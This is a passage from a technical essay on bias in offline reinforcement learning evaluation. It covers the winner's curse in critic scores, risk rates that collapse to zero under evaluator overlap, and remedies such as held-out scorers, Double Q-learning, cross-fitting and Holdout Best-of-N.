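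$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i\hat Q_i\big]-q=\sigma\,m_k,\qquad m_k=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,k\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx.$$

With ten actions, the critic overrates the action it scores highest by an average of $m_k \approx 1.54$ standard deviations, even though it has no bias towards any particular action. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder for something of uncertain worth is often the one who overestimated it most.

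Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, found the same effect in Q-learning, whose targets use the highest-valued next action. They assumed errors spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, which makes the target too high by $\gamma\varepsilon(k-1)/(k+1)$ on average when $k$ actions are equally good. The table compares the two kinds of error, leaving out $\gamma$ and measuring the excess in standard deviations.

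| Number of actions | Excess with normal errors | Excess with evenly spread errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.42 |
| 25 | 1.97 | 1.60 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.70 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.73 |

The excess grows quickly at first and then more slowly. With normal errors it keeps growing with $k$ without a fixed limit, but is never more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln k}$. With evenly spread errors it levels off at $1.73\sigma$, because no error can be larger than $\varepsilon$. A critic that is occasionally very wrong is therefore more dangerous when there are many actions to choose from.

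For the 25 dose combinations in the sepsis problem, an error of 0.05 per action would make the score about 0.10 too high if all the doses were equally good. Scoring more patients would make the estimate more precise but would not reduce this excess. The excess is smaller when actions share some of their error. If the errors of any two actions have a correlation of 0.5, it is multiplied by $\sqrt{0.5}$, which brings it down to about 0.07.

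The critic's score overstates the policy's value most when all actions are equally good. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper *The Optimizer's Curse*, simulated a choice among three options with normal errors of standard deviation 1. When the true values were equal, the chosen option fell short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. When the true values were 1 apart, the shortfall was 0.54, and the simulation picked the best option 73% of the time. When they were 2 apart, the shortfall was 0.21, and it picked the best option 92% of the time. Because of a simulation error, the original 2006 paper had given a shortfall of only 0.22 for values 1 apart, so the shortfall shrinks much more slowly as the values move apart than it first appeared to.

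Thrun and Schwartz expected large overestimates in navigation, where many movements are about equally good, and small ones in games with few good moves. Neighbouring doses of a drug are probably more like navigation. If the doses are equivalent, choosing one over another does no harm and the only error is in the score, so an inflated score doesn't prove that the policy is bad.

The formula covers one choice in one state, but a policy makes a choice for every kind of patient. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) point out in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* that this greatly worsens the winner's curse, because a policy that depends on many details of each case can exploit many more errors.

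### More candidates, higher scores and worse actions

Singh (2026), in *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering*, tested what happens when a critic has more candidates to choose from. The test takes place on a plane. An action $a$ moves a point from $s$ to $s+a$, and its exact value is minus the remaining distance to a goal $g$:

$$Q^\star(s,a,g)=-\lVert s+a-g\rVert$$

The training data contain 20,000 moves, none longer than 0.40. The test has 200 goals, all close enough that the best move is shorter than 0.40, so finding it never requires going beyond the data. For each goal, Singh randomly sampled up to 256 candidate moves, 71% of them longer than any in the data. All critics chose from the same candidates. The exact value of every move is known, so the results can be scored without a learned scorer.

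Three of the four critics were contrastive, which means they learned to distinguish a logged move's goal from the goals of other moves. The raw version multiplies two learned vectors, one for the state and action and one for the goal. The cosine version uses only the angle between the vectors, which keeps its scores within fixed limits. The hybrid version adds some training on values but still selects by the angle. The fourth critic, TD-Q, learns values directly from rewards, using targets like those of Q-learning.

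The critics' scores for the moves they selected rose with the number of candidates $K$, because adding candidates to a pool can't lower its maximum. But the exact value of the selected move fell for all three contrastive critics. The table shows the results at $K=256$. Regret is the gap in exact value between the selected move and the best one in the pool, and the ranges are standard deviations over five training runs.

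| How the move was chosen | Average regret | Moves longer than any in the data |
|---|---|---|
| TD-Q | 0.078 ± 0.053 | 1% |
| At random | 0.570 | 71% |
| Cosine | 0.644 ± 0.346 | 60% |
| Hybrid | 0.856 ± 0.236 | 78% |
| Raw | 0.978 ± 0.106 | 94% |

The raw critic did much worse than chance. The cosine critic varied so much between runs that its average is hard to distinguish from chance. Singh explains that a larger pool hurts because it is more likely to contain a bad move that the critic rates above everything else. If 1% of candidates are such moves, the chance of drawing at least one is 15% with 16 candidates and 92% with 256.

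TD-Q stayed close to the best available choice, so heavy selection doesn't always ruin a policy. A perfectly trained raw critic would also have ranked these moves correctly, so the failure came from errors in training. Unlike the other critics, TD-Q was trained mainly to judge how good each move was. In a simulated maze, Singh varied the type of training and the type of network separately, and the training made the larger difference. Agreement with a reference ranking, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.41 to 0.70 when a network of the raw type learned from values, but only to 0.46 when a contrastive critic used a more flexible network.

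The maze results are weaker evidence than those on the plane. The reference ranking for the maze came from critics trained in much the same way as TD-Q, which Singh acknowledges may have favoured TD-Q. When Singh ran the selected moves in the simulator, TD-Q's advantage over the raw critic was only 0.005 in discounted return, too small to distinguish from zero. However, each critic chose only one move before the same policy took over, which may have kept the difference small.

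On the plane, the scores rose for the critic that chose well and for the three that chose badly, so the rise would not have revealed a bad choice. Only the exact values showed which critic had chosen well.

### Conservative critics

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning have long known that critics overrate unfamiliar actions, and many use conservative critics for this reason. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the values of actions that are rare in the log. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) trains its critic without evaluating actions outside the log. Both can reduce these errors, but the proof at the start of this section applies to any critic, including a conservative one.

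In the three-state example, suppose a conservative method subtracts 3 from every value of action C. The greedy policy now takes A, B and B, and its true value rises from 2.67 to 5.00. Its score is 5.67, still the highest of all 27 policies. The logged policy still scores 4.67, so the critic's estimate of the gain is 1.00, although both policies have a true value of 5.00. The remaining error comes from action B in state 2, whose value the penalty doesn't change.

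A much stronger penalty could solve part of the problem. If it kept the critic's value for every action at or below the true value, the score would be a lower limit on the policy's value, however the policy chose its actions. The greedy policy would still score highest, but its score would not exceed its true value. However, it is hard to know whether the penalty is large enough for actions with no recorded outcomes.

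Rollouts by Hossain and colleagues suggest that conservative critics help, but not enough for steering to improve on the frozen actor on average. They moved the actor's actions up the slope of each of three critics, with the same steering strength, and averaged the returns over 12 combinations of robot task and goal. The average was 438 with an ordinary critic, 1,356 with CQL and 1,438 with IQL, compared with 1,507 for the actor without steering. CQL beat the unsteered actor in 4 of the 12 combinations, and IQL in 5.

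## How risk rates based on a threshold collapse to zero

An average can hide a few terrible decisions, so researchers often report a risk rate next to a policy's average score. A common one is the threshold risk rate, the share of states in which the policy's action scores below a fixed cut-off. If the critic that built the policy also supplies these scores, the rate tends to drop to zero, whether or not the policy is safe.

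### Two rates and a robustness score

Hossain and colleagues define two such rates for their simulated robots. Their scorer values every logged action, and the 10th and 5th percentiles of those values become the cut-offs $\tau_{10}$ and $\tau_5$:

$$\text{Cat}=\frac1N\sum_i\mathbf 1\big[\hat Q_e(s_i,\pi(s_i))<\tau_{10}\big],\qquad \text{Con}=\frac1N\sum_i\mathbf 1\big[\hat Q_e(s_i,\pi(s_i))<\tau_{5}\big]$$

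The symbol $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Cat is the "catastrophic" rate and Con the "constraint-violation" rate. A robustness score combines them:

$$\text{Rob}=1-\text{Cat}-0.5\,\text{Con}$$

By definition, the logged actions have a catastrophic rate of 10%, a constraint-violation rate of 5% and a robustness score of 0.875. The names of the two rates are misleading, because neither formula contains a constraint and a "catastrophe" is always at least as common as a "constraint violation": every value below the 5th percentile is also below the 10th.

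Hossain and colleagues chose percentile thresholds because fitted critics produce values in a narrow range, where a round number such as zero would mean little. A percentile adapts to any range, but it also always labels a tenth of the logged actions catastrophic, so logs from careful and reckless clinicians would both have a rate of 10%.

### Why the greedy policy escapes the cut-off

Suppose the critic that built the greedy policy also scores it. The greedy action has the highest value in its state, so if it falls below a cut-off, the logged action in that state must fall below it too. The greedy policy's catastrophic rate therefore can't exceed 10%, and its robustness score can't be lower than 0.875. The rate is exactly zero when even the lowest greedy value reaches the cut-off:

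$$\min_i\,\max_a\hat Q(s_i,a)\;\ge\;\tau_{10}$$

The same comparison works against any other policy, so no policy can have a lower rate than the greedy one at any cut-off. Whether the rate reaches zero depends on why some logged values are low. If a tenth of the patients are so ill that the critic rates every dose below the cut-off, the greedy policy's actions will also fall below it in those states. If the low values come from poor choices of dose, the rate reaches zero as long as the critic rates one dose in each state above the cut-off, even if it has overrated that dose.

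In the three-state example, suppose an action counts as risky if its value is below 4.5. None of the greedy policy's three actions is risky by the critic's estimates, but two are by their true values. The logged policy has one risky action by either measure. Using the critic's estimates therefore makes the greedy policy appear to remove the risk, when it actually doubles the number of risky actions.

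Weaker steering has a milder version of the same effect. Let $p_\eta$ be the probability that the steered policy picks an action whose critic value is below the cut-off $\tau$. The formula for how steering changes an average gives

$$\frac{d p_\eta}{d\eta}=p_\eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[\hat Q\mid\hat Q<\tau\big]-\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[\hat Q\big]\Big)\le 0.$$

The bracket compares the average value of the actions below the cut-off with the average over all actions, which can't be smaller. Stronger steering therefore never raises the reported rate. In state 1 of the example, with the same reference policy as before, the reported and true rates move in opposite directions:

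| Steering strength $\eta$ | Probability of an action below 4.5 by the critic's values | Probability by the true values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 20% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 49% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 87% |

Hossain and colleagues say that both rates become degenerate for critic-maximizing methods under the original deployment critic. They don't report the rates, but their statistics on the critic's values allow a check. The values for the logged actions have a mean of 0.0127 and a standard deviation of 0.0074. If these values are roughly normal, their 10th percentile is near 0.003, about a tenth of the lowest greedy value, 0.0297.

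The conclusion holds without assuming that the values are normally distributed. The lowest logged value is −0.0077, so if 90% of the logged values were at least 0.015, their average would exceed 0.0127. The cut-off must therefore be below 0.015, and no greedy action can fall under it. No action chosen by BCQ, a method that picks the action the critic scores highest among those likely in the log, can fall under it either, because the lowest BCQ value is 0.0160.

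### One network, two risk rates

A rate of zero can also come from the way a policy picks its actions. Hossain and colleagues used their held-out scorer to score one cloned network in two modes. In the first, the network always took its most probable action, and in the second, it sampled actions according to their probabilities. The frozen actor has the same weights as the clone and also samples its actions.

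| Policy | Average score | Catastrophic rate | Constraint-violation rate | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone, most probable action | 0.0322 | 0% | 0% | 1.0000 |
| Clone, sampled action | 0.0305 | 7.02% | 4.43% | 0.9077 |
| Frozen actor | 0.0306 | 7.20% | 4.91% | 0.9035 |
| Frozen actor combined with trained prior | 0.0301 | 8.77% | 5.15% | 0.8866 |

Sampling sometimes produces unusual actions, some of which have low values, and always taking the most probable action excludes them. Hossain and colleagues conclude that the clone's perfect record is largely an artefact of the evaluation mode, and the size of the effect supports them. The combined policy looks 8.8 percentage points riskier than the clone when the clone always takes its most probable action, but less than 2 points riskier when the clone samples its actions.

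The clone was built without a critic, so evaluator overlap can't explain its risk rate of zero. The result also shows how easy this cut-off is to clear. In every state tested, the clone's most probable action reached the cut-off, so the action the scorer rates highest must reach it too.

A similar effect probably explains some very low rates for a simulated running robot, where the scorer evaluates each policy's average action. The frozen actor's catastrophic rates were 0.8%, 0.9% and 2.3% for the three goals, compared with 10% for the log it imitates.

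### What a zero can't tell a reader

A risk rate can't rank policies when it is zero for all of them. Under the original critic, BCQ's actions have little more than half the average value of the greedy policy's, yet both policies have a catastrophic rate of zero. Under the held-out scorer, the greedy policy, CQL and IQL all have a worst-case rate of 0.0000.

A rate of zero also has no useful bootstrap confidence interval. The bootstrap recalculates the rate on random resamples of the data, and every resample gives zero, so the interval has no width. An exact calculation gives a 95% upper limit of $1-0.05^{1/n}$, or about $3/n$, on the probability of an event when none of $n$ independent cases has one. For 500 states, that is 0.6%, but this limit accounts only for the choice of states and not for the critic's errors. The same formula is much more informative about real events. If a robot completes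 100 independent runs without falling, the upper limit on its chance of falling in a run is 3%.

The rate also depends only on the critic's predictions. An action counts as catastrophic if its predicted value falls below a percentile threshold, even if no robot falls or patient dies.

### Counting harm instead of predicting it

A risk rate based on a threshold can still be meaningful if it concerns performance in the environment. For example, *SCOPE-RL* (2023), which describes a software library for offline evaluation, defines a safety violation rate as the probability that a deployed policy performs worse than a preset requirement, such as the behaviour policy's performance.

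Replacing the cut-off with another summary of the critic's values wouldn't help either. The greedy policy has the highest critic value in every state, so it also has the highest median and the highest average over its worst tenth of states. To avoid this problem, the numbers need to come from observed outcomes.

Most recent work on safe offline reinforcement learning uses observed outcomes. In this field the log records a cost as well as a reward, and the policy must keep its cost within a limit. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* builds its policy with a hazard critic, which estimates the worst future violation. The policy samples several actions and discards those the hazard critic scores as unsafe, unless that would discard all of them. A risk rate from that critic would therefore count only the states in which it scored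 every sampled action as unsafe.

The study instead runs each policy in a simulator and divides the average cost per episode by the limit, so values up to 1 count as safe. Its method met the limit in all 26 tasks. But in the driving tasks the average normalized cost was 0.70, or 3.5 units per episode against a limit of 5, even with the hazard critic filtering the actions. According to the study, this criterion covers average cost and does not show that every state was safe.

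*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same ratio on 17 tasks, with costs for events such as collisions and leaving the road. Both studies run 20 episodes for each of three trained policies. Even if none of those 60 episodes contained a collision, and the three policies were treated as one, the upper bound on the chance of a collision would be 4.9% per episode. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also divides cost by the cost limit, and repeats the test at several limits.

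The ratio still depends on the chosen limit. A driving policy with an average cost of 8 fails under a limit of 5 but passes in *Monotone Viability Learning*, which sets the limit at 10. Other papers use the name "normalized cost" for different scales. In *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), 0 and 1 stand for a minimum and a maximum cost, so a value below 1 doesn't show that the policy met its limit. In *OSIL* (2026), 0 is the cost of a policy trained with known costs, and 1 is the maximum cost of an episode. A reader can convert any of these back into costs per episode, but not the share of actions below a critic's 10th percentile.

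In medicine, a cut-off can be set on a clinical measurement, so it stays the same whichever critic built the policy. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) tested insulin policies on 30 virtual patients with diabetes in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*. They measured the share of time that blood glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and the share of episodes that ended early because it fell below 10 or rose above 600. Only the policies trained on records with their original, irregular timing improved consistently on both measures.

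Reporting a policy's score in clinical units is not enough if the score still comes from a model. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a survival rate of 84.4% for its policy and 81.3% for clinicians, but nobody received the policy's treatments. The study grouped logged treatments by critic value, calculated the share of survivors in each group, and read off the survival rate that matched the policy's average critic value. If the critic overrates the policy's treatments, this method overestimates the policy's survival rate.

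*Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support* (Qin, Yu and Wang, 2025) checks each recommended treatment against fixed ranges for vital signs and a list of contraindications. But it runs its policies in a learned model of patients, so an error in that model could keep a simulated patient's readings inside the safe ranges. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) also uses a learned simulator, in its case of sepsis patients. It tracks lactate, a marker of poor oxygen supply to the tissues, separately from the reward, so dangerous readings remain visible even when the return is good.

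A cost signal also needs checking against the harm it represents. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its cost for simulated diabetes patients with an established index of glucose risk and concludes that lower cost goes with lower risk. But it also describes the correlation as negative, which contradicts that conclusion unless one of the scales is reversed.

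### Average cost and the worst episodes

An average of observed costs can also hide rare, high costs. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. Its average cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25. The paper therefore adds a tail average, the mean cost of the worst 10% of episodes, which is 100 in this example.

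In one test on simulated navigation tasks, each trained policy ran for 100 episodes. Across nine combinations of algorithm and task, every tail average exceeded the budget. One algorithm had an average cost of 19 but a tail average of 139. *BCPPO* (2026) reports a less extreme result, in which 18 of 175 trained policies met the budget on average but exceeded it in the tail. These policies learned by trial and error in a simulator, but the tail average can be measured for any policy that can be run. *OSIL* reports a version for offline learning that uses the worst 20% of runs.

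A tail average needs many episodes, because the worst tenth of 100 episodes is only ten. It should also appear alongside the return, since a robot that stays still may avoid every hazard. When Tetteh and Fleming penalized costs more heavily in one navigation task, the return fell towards zero while the tail average stayed above about 130.

### Cost critics when a policy can't be run

Without rollouts, a researcher can train a separate critic to predict costs. If the policy chooses actions for their low predicted cost, the same critic can't then verify that they are safe, because the winner's curse tends to make the chosen actions' predicted costs too low. Suppose every action in a state truly costs 11, the limit is 10, and the critic's errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. A single action appears to meet the limit 16% of the time, but at least one of ten actions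 appears to meet it 82% of the time.

A cost critic also has to be more accurate than a reward critic, because its estimates must place each action on the correct side of the limit. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that a reward critic's values can all be wrong and still lead to good choices if they rank the actions correctly. The paper trains several cost critics and uses their average estimate plus a multiple of their standard deviation, which guards against underestimates unless the critics all make the same one.

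Fitting the cost critic separately removes the direct overlap but does not guarantee accuracy. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested cost critics fitted by FQE as a guide for choosing between two policies. The critics often predicted that every option would exceed the limit, and the resulting behaviour was too cautious and earned little reward. The paper suggests that errors in off-policy evaluation may be the cause. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls such evaluation "highly unstable" and presents a training method that avoids it.

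Another option is to reweight logged outcomes. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses importance weights to estimate how a new policy's returns would be distributed, including the low-return tail. The method relies on observed returns, but uneven weights make rare disasters especially hard to estimate.

### Are the rates good enough for comparisons?

Hossain and colleagues call their rates "evaluator-relative diagnostics, not absolute safety boundaries". On this view, a rate has to show which of two policies is riskier but doesn't have to measure real danger.

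But overlap undermines this comparison, because a greedy policy scored by its own critic can't have a higher rate than any other policy. Its low rate therefore doesn't show whether it is less risky than the others. A comparison can be informative if the scoring critic wasn't used to build either policy and both policies pick actions in the same way.

Hossain and colleagues' tests of damaged priors come close to these conditions. In these tests, a prior that no critic had helped to build controlled the running robot without the frozen actor. With a randomly initialized prior, the catastrophic rate was between 61% and 82%, depending on the goal. The high rate correctly indicated a useless policy, whose rollout return averaged 86 across four robot tasks, against 1,410 for the frozen actor. With noise added to a trained prior, the policy was almost as bad, with an average return of just 194,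 but the catastrophic rate was only 1.9% to 4.6%, less than half that of the logged actions.

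## How a held-out scorer removes the winner's curse

A critic that took no part in building a policy makes errors too, but they don't cluster on the actions the policy chose. This is enough to remove the winner's curse from an average score. With the policy and the $n$ states fixed, a held-out scorer's expected result is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat J(\pi)\mid\pi\big]=\frac1n\sum_i Q^{\pi}\big(s_i,\pi(s_i)\big)+\frac1n\sum_i\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon_e\big(s_i,\pi(s_i)\big)\mid\pi\big].$$

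The expectation is over the scorers that training could have produced. The first term is the policy's true value in these states, and the second is the bias. The bias is zero if the scorer's errors are independent of the policy, so that an action's expected error is the same whether or not the policy chose it, and if those expected errors average zero over the chosen actions. Independence alone isn't enough, because a scorer trained on another hospital's records could still overrate the same drug.

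In the example of 25 equally good doses, the construction critic overrated the dose it scored highest by about 0.10 on average. A held-out scorer with equally large errors has an average error of zero on that dose.

A held-out scorer doesn't need to be more accurate than the construction critic to remove the winner's curse. But an unbiased scorer can still be wrong, and scoring more states reduces its error only if the errors in different states are largely independent. A single network tends to make similar errors in similar states.

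### The three-state example with a second scorer

Suppose an independent scorer rates the actions in the three-state example. It assigns scores of 3, 4 and 1 to the greedy policy's actions, and 4, 7 and 4 to the logged policy's.

| | True value | Construction critic | Held-out scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, greedy action C | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| State 2, greedy action B | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| State 3, greedy action C | 1 | 6 | 1 |
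| Greedy policy, average | 2.67 | 6.67 | 2.67 |
| Logged policy, average | 5.00 | 4.67 | 5.00 |

The held-out scorer is off by 1 on four of the six actions, but its errors cancel in both averages. They cancel exactly only because the example is built that way, and a real scorer's errors would cancel on average over many training runs. The held-out scorer scores the greedy policy 2.33 behind, which is the true gap, whereas the construction critic scored it 2.00 ahead.

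A held-out scorer helps less with threshold risk rates than with averages, because errors that cancel in an average may not cancel in a count. With the held-out scorer and the earlier cut-off of 4.5, the greedy policy has three risky actions and the logged policy has two, but the true numbers are two and one. If an action is truly worth 5 and the scorer's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the action's score falls below 4.5 in 31% of training runs. Using a held-out scorer removes the overlap, but noise can still push a risk rate up or down.

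### Double Q-learning

Reinforcement learning has separated choosing from valuing since 2010, when van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, applied the idea to the targets of Q-learning. Those targets use the highest-valued next action and take its value from the same critic that picked it. Van Hasselt instead divides the samples into two sets, A and B, and estimates every action's value $\mu$ separately from each. Set A picks the action $a^*$ with the highest estimate, and set B supplies its value. If both sets of estimates are unbiased and independent, then

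$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\mu^B_{a^*}\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mu_{a^*}\big]\;\le\;\max_a\mu_a.$$

The equality means the estimate is unbiased for the chosen action. The inequality holds because set A sometimes picks an action that isn't the best. Q-learning needs the value of the best action, so the estimate is too low for Q-learning. Scoring a policy requires only the value of the chosen action, which the estimate gets right on average.

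The full algorithm keeps two critics and picks one at random to update at each step. An update to the first critic, with learning rate $\alpha$, is

$$Q^A(s,a)\leftarrow Q^A(s,a)+\alpha\big(r+\gamma\,Q^B(s',a^*)-Q^A(s,a)\big),\qquad a^*=\arg\max_{a'}Q^A(s',a').$$

Van Hasselt tested Double Q-learning on roulette, with 170 possible one-dollar bets and the option of walking away. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, so the best plan is to leave, and a single bet before leaving is worth about −$0.05. After 100,000 rounds of updates, ordinary Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. With a better schedule of learning rates, it still valued them at about $9.60. Double Q-learning converged much more quickly and showed no significant underestimation.

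Like TD3's twin critics, these two aren't independent scorers of the final policy. The method is meant for training, and researchers still develop it for that. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) studies a version for deep networks. *CARE-VI* ranks candidate actions with two selector critics and scores the winner with a separate evaluator critic. Its target uses the lower of the evaluator's value and the selectors' average. Using the lower value may help training, and CARE-VI had the highest average return in all twelve combinations of base algorithm and simulated robot task. But that value would make a poor final score, because it is too low on average if the evaluator is unbiased.

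### Splitting the log

The simplest way to score a finished policy is to split the log into two halves. The developer assigns whole patients to each half at random, because the same chance events can affect many steps of a stay. The developer uses only the first half to build the policy, including its critic, reference policy and settings. Once the policy is fixed, the developer trains a scorer for it on the second half by FQE, then averages the scorer's values over the first states of the patients in that half.

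Bastani and colleagues describe a four-way split, which divides each half again. Dividing the second half keeps the scorer's training cases apart from the cases it scores. This matters most for doubly robust estimates, because a flexible model's errors on its own training cases are too small to show how much correction it needs.

Splitting leaves less data for each step, which is a serious drawback when data are scarce. Four equal parts of the sepsis training log would have about 1,010 patients each, and some treatments are rare even in the full log. Cross-fitting recovers some of the loss. With five folds, the developer trains a model on four of them, applies it to the fifth, and repeats this until every fold has been left out once. Each case gets an estimate from a model fitted without it and is used to train the other four models.

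Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAVE*, use excluded-fold critics for robots that learn from a mixture of successful and failed attempts. They divide the recorded episodes into two folds and train one critic for each fold, using only the other fold. That critic, $V$, estimates how well the task is going from a given state. It then rates each stretch of 20 actions in the excluded fold. For a stretch that doesn't end the episode, the rating is

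$$A_t=V(s_{t+20})-V(s_t)-\frac{20}{C},$$

where the last term is a charge for the time used and $C$ is a constant for each task. The top 30% of stretches in each task get a positive label and the rest a negative one. The policy trains on both groups with the label as an input, and always receives the positive label when it runs.

Zhao and colleagues compared this with a critic that rates its own training episodes. The table shows the policies' success rates on two simulated benchmarks, averaged over five training runs.

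| Critics that supplied the labels | Updates per critic | LIBERO-Plus | RoboTwin Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, rating its own training episodes | 8,000 | 84.8% | 43.4% |
| Two excluded-fold critics | 8,000 | 87.0% | 45.2% |
| Five excluded-fold critics | 8,000 | 84.7% | 43.3% |
| Two excluded-fold critics | 4,000 | 84.1% | 42.7% |

Only one of the three cross-fitted versions beat the single critic that rated its own episodes, so this is weak evidence that excluding folds produces a better policy. Excluding folds did change the ratings. About 14% of the stretches that the two-fold method labeled positive would have been labeled negative under the single critic. On a separate set of episodes, the two-fold critics' predicted returns were off by 0.048 on average, compared with 0.054 for the single critic. This is a little surprising, since each two-fold critic had learned from only half as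 many episodes.

Both critics are construction critics because their labels shape the policy. Neither is a held-out scorer of that policy, even if the episodes it labels were excluded from its training data. Zhao and colleagues measure success by running the policies in simulators and on a physical robot.

### Refitting the scorer or relearning the policy

Suppose a developer trains a policy on the whole log and then cross-fits only the scorer. Each scoring model leaves out the cases it scores, but the policy has learned from those cases as well as from the folds used to train the scoring model. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) shows that this partial remedy can be worse than none.

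Li's benchmark concerns organizations that can treat only a fixed share of people, such as a company that can afford only a limited number of retention offers. A policy estimates how much each person would benefit and treats those with the highest estimates. The table shows the bias of doubly robust estimates on two datasets, one fully synthetic and the other, IHDP, combining real people's characteristics with simulated outcomes. Because the outcomes in both are simulated, the true value of every policy is known. All biases are relative to the true value of the policy learned from the full sample.

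| Procedure | Synthetic data | IHDP |
|---|---|---|
| The policy and the outcome model both learn from all the evaluation data | +0.18 | +0.24 |
| The policy stays fixed, and cross-fitting refits the outcome model | +0.25 | +0.28 |
| Each fold gets a policy learned without it | +0.02 | −0.02 |

The first procedure overstates the policy's value by 24% on the synthetic data and by 7% on IHDP. Across eight settings with known effects, refitting only the outcome model increased the bias by 16% to 36%. Relearning the policy in each fold reduced the bias by 58% to 92%, measured against the true values of the relearned policies.

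Why would a better outcome model make the estimate worse? The doubly robust estimate is

$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_i\Big[\hat\mu\big(x_i,\pi(x_i)\big)+w_i\big(y_i-\hat\mu(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big],$$

where $x_i$ describes a person, $a_i$ is the logged action, $y_i$ is the recorded outcome and $\hat\mu$ is the outcome model. The weight $w_i$ is zero if the policy would have acted differently. Otherwise it is one divided by the probability of the logged action.

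Suppose a customer's recorded outcome was 1 higher than expected through luck, and the policy picks this customer because of it. The earlier policy treated such customers half the time, so the correction multiplies the outcome model's error by 2. A model trained on this customer might absorb 0.6 of the luck into its prediction, leaving an error of 0.4. The customer's contribution is then too high by $0.6+2\times0.4=1.4$. A model that was not trained on this customer might predict the expected outcome correctly, but the recorded outcome still includes the luck, so the error is 1 and the contribution is too high by $2\times1=2$.

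Customers whose logged action differs from the policy's choice get no correction, so for them the model that absorbed luck can be more optimistic. Li derives an exact expression for the difference between the two estimates, but its sign depends on the data and the learning method. In another test, which used different kinds of model for the policy and the outcomes, refitting increased the optimism on four of five datasets and made almost no difference on the fifth. The main result also comes from a narrow range of data, since seven of the eight settings use the same people's characteristics. On three datasets from randomized trials, the original estimates weren't noticeably too high.

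Relearning the policy in each fold means scoring several slightly different policies, each learned from part of the data, so the result describes the learning procedure rather than the one policy that the organization would deploy. In Li's two main datasets the difference was small, as the last row of the table shows. No split is necessary if the policy came from an independent sample.

### Several scores from the same judge

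A judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs, may give the same answer different scores on different calls, so a developer can hold out scores instead of data. In *Holdout Best-of-N*, Shah and Li (2026) study the case in which a judge has already scored every candidate answer $K$ times. They want to know what the winner's long-run average score from that judge would be if a policy averaged $J$ fresh scores for each candidate and picked the one with the highest average.

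Suppose there are two candidates with three scores each, and the policy would use two scores to select.

| Candidate | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 6 | 6 | 7.00 |
| Y | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.67 |

Selecting by the overall average and reporting that average gives X a score of 7.00. Holdout Best-of-N instead leaves out each column in turn. Columns 1 and 2 select X, which scores 6 in column 3. Columns 2 and 3 select Y, which scores 7 in column 1. Columns 3 and 1 select X, which scores 6 in column 2. The estimate is the average of these three scores, 6.33. The unusually high 9 helped X win twice but never counted towards X's evaluation.

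With independent scores whose distribution stays the same from call to call, the estimate is exactly unbiased for a policy that selects with two scores. Shah and Li prove that an unbiased estimate from the existing scores is possible only if $J$ is smaller than $K$, whatever formula the developer uses, unless more is known about the scores. The simplest case shows why. Suppose a judge gives only a pass (1) or a fail (0), candidate X passes with probability $p$, and candidate Y always fails. A policy that selects on one score picks X whenever X passes, and half the time when both fail. The expected quality of its choice is

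$$p\Big(p+\frac{1-p}{2}\Big)=\frac{p}{2}+\frac{p^2}{2}.$$

With one recorded score for X, any estimate takes one value after a pass and another after a fail, so its expectation is linear in $p$ and cannot match a formula with a $p^2$ term. Two scores are enough, because the chance that both are passes is $p^2$.

With $K$ recorded scores, we can therefore evaluate without bias a policy that selects on at most $K-1$ of them. This policy differs slightly from the one that selects on all $K$, and it can perform better. Shah and Li give an example with two candidates in which selecting on one score yields an average quality of 0.375 and selecting on two yields 0.344.

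Removing the bias also adds noise. For two equally good candidates and normal scores with standard deviation $\sigma$, Holdout has a mean squared error of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma^2(K-1)}{\pi K\sqrt{2K-3}}$$

when it selects with $K-1$ scores. Reporting the higher of the two averages has an error of only $\sigma^2/K$. At $K=16$, that is $0.118\sigma^2$ for Holdout and $0.063\sigma^2$ for the biased method. In the worst case, the error of the best unbiased method shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$, while a biased method can achieve $1/K$.

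But most developers want an average over many prompts, where the bias matters more. At $K=16$, the higher average is too high by about $0.14\sigma$ on average for such prompts. Over 1,000 of them, Holdout's errors largely cancel, leaving a typical error of about $0.011\sigma$, but the higher average is still too high by about $0.14\sigma$. Holdout's extra noise also shrinks if $J$ stays fixed while $K$ grows, because the additional scores go to evaluation.

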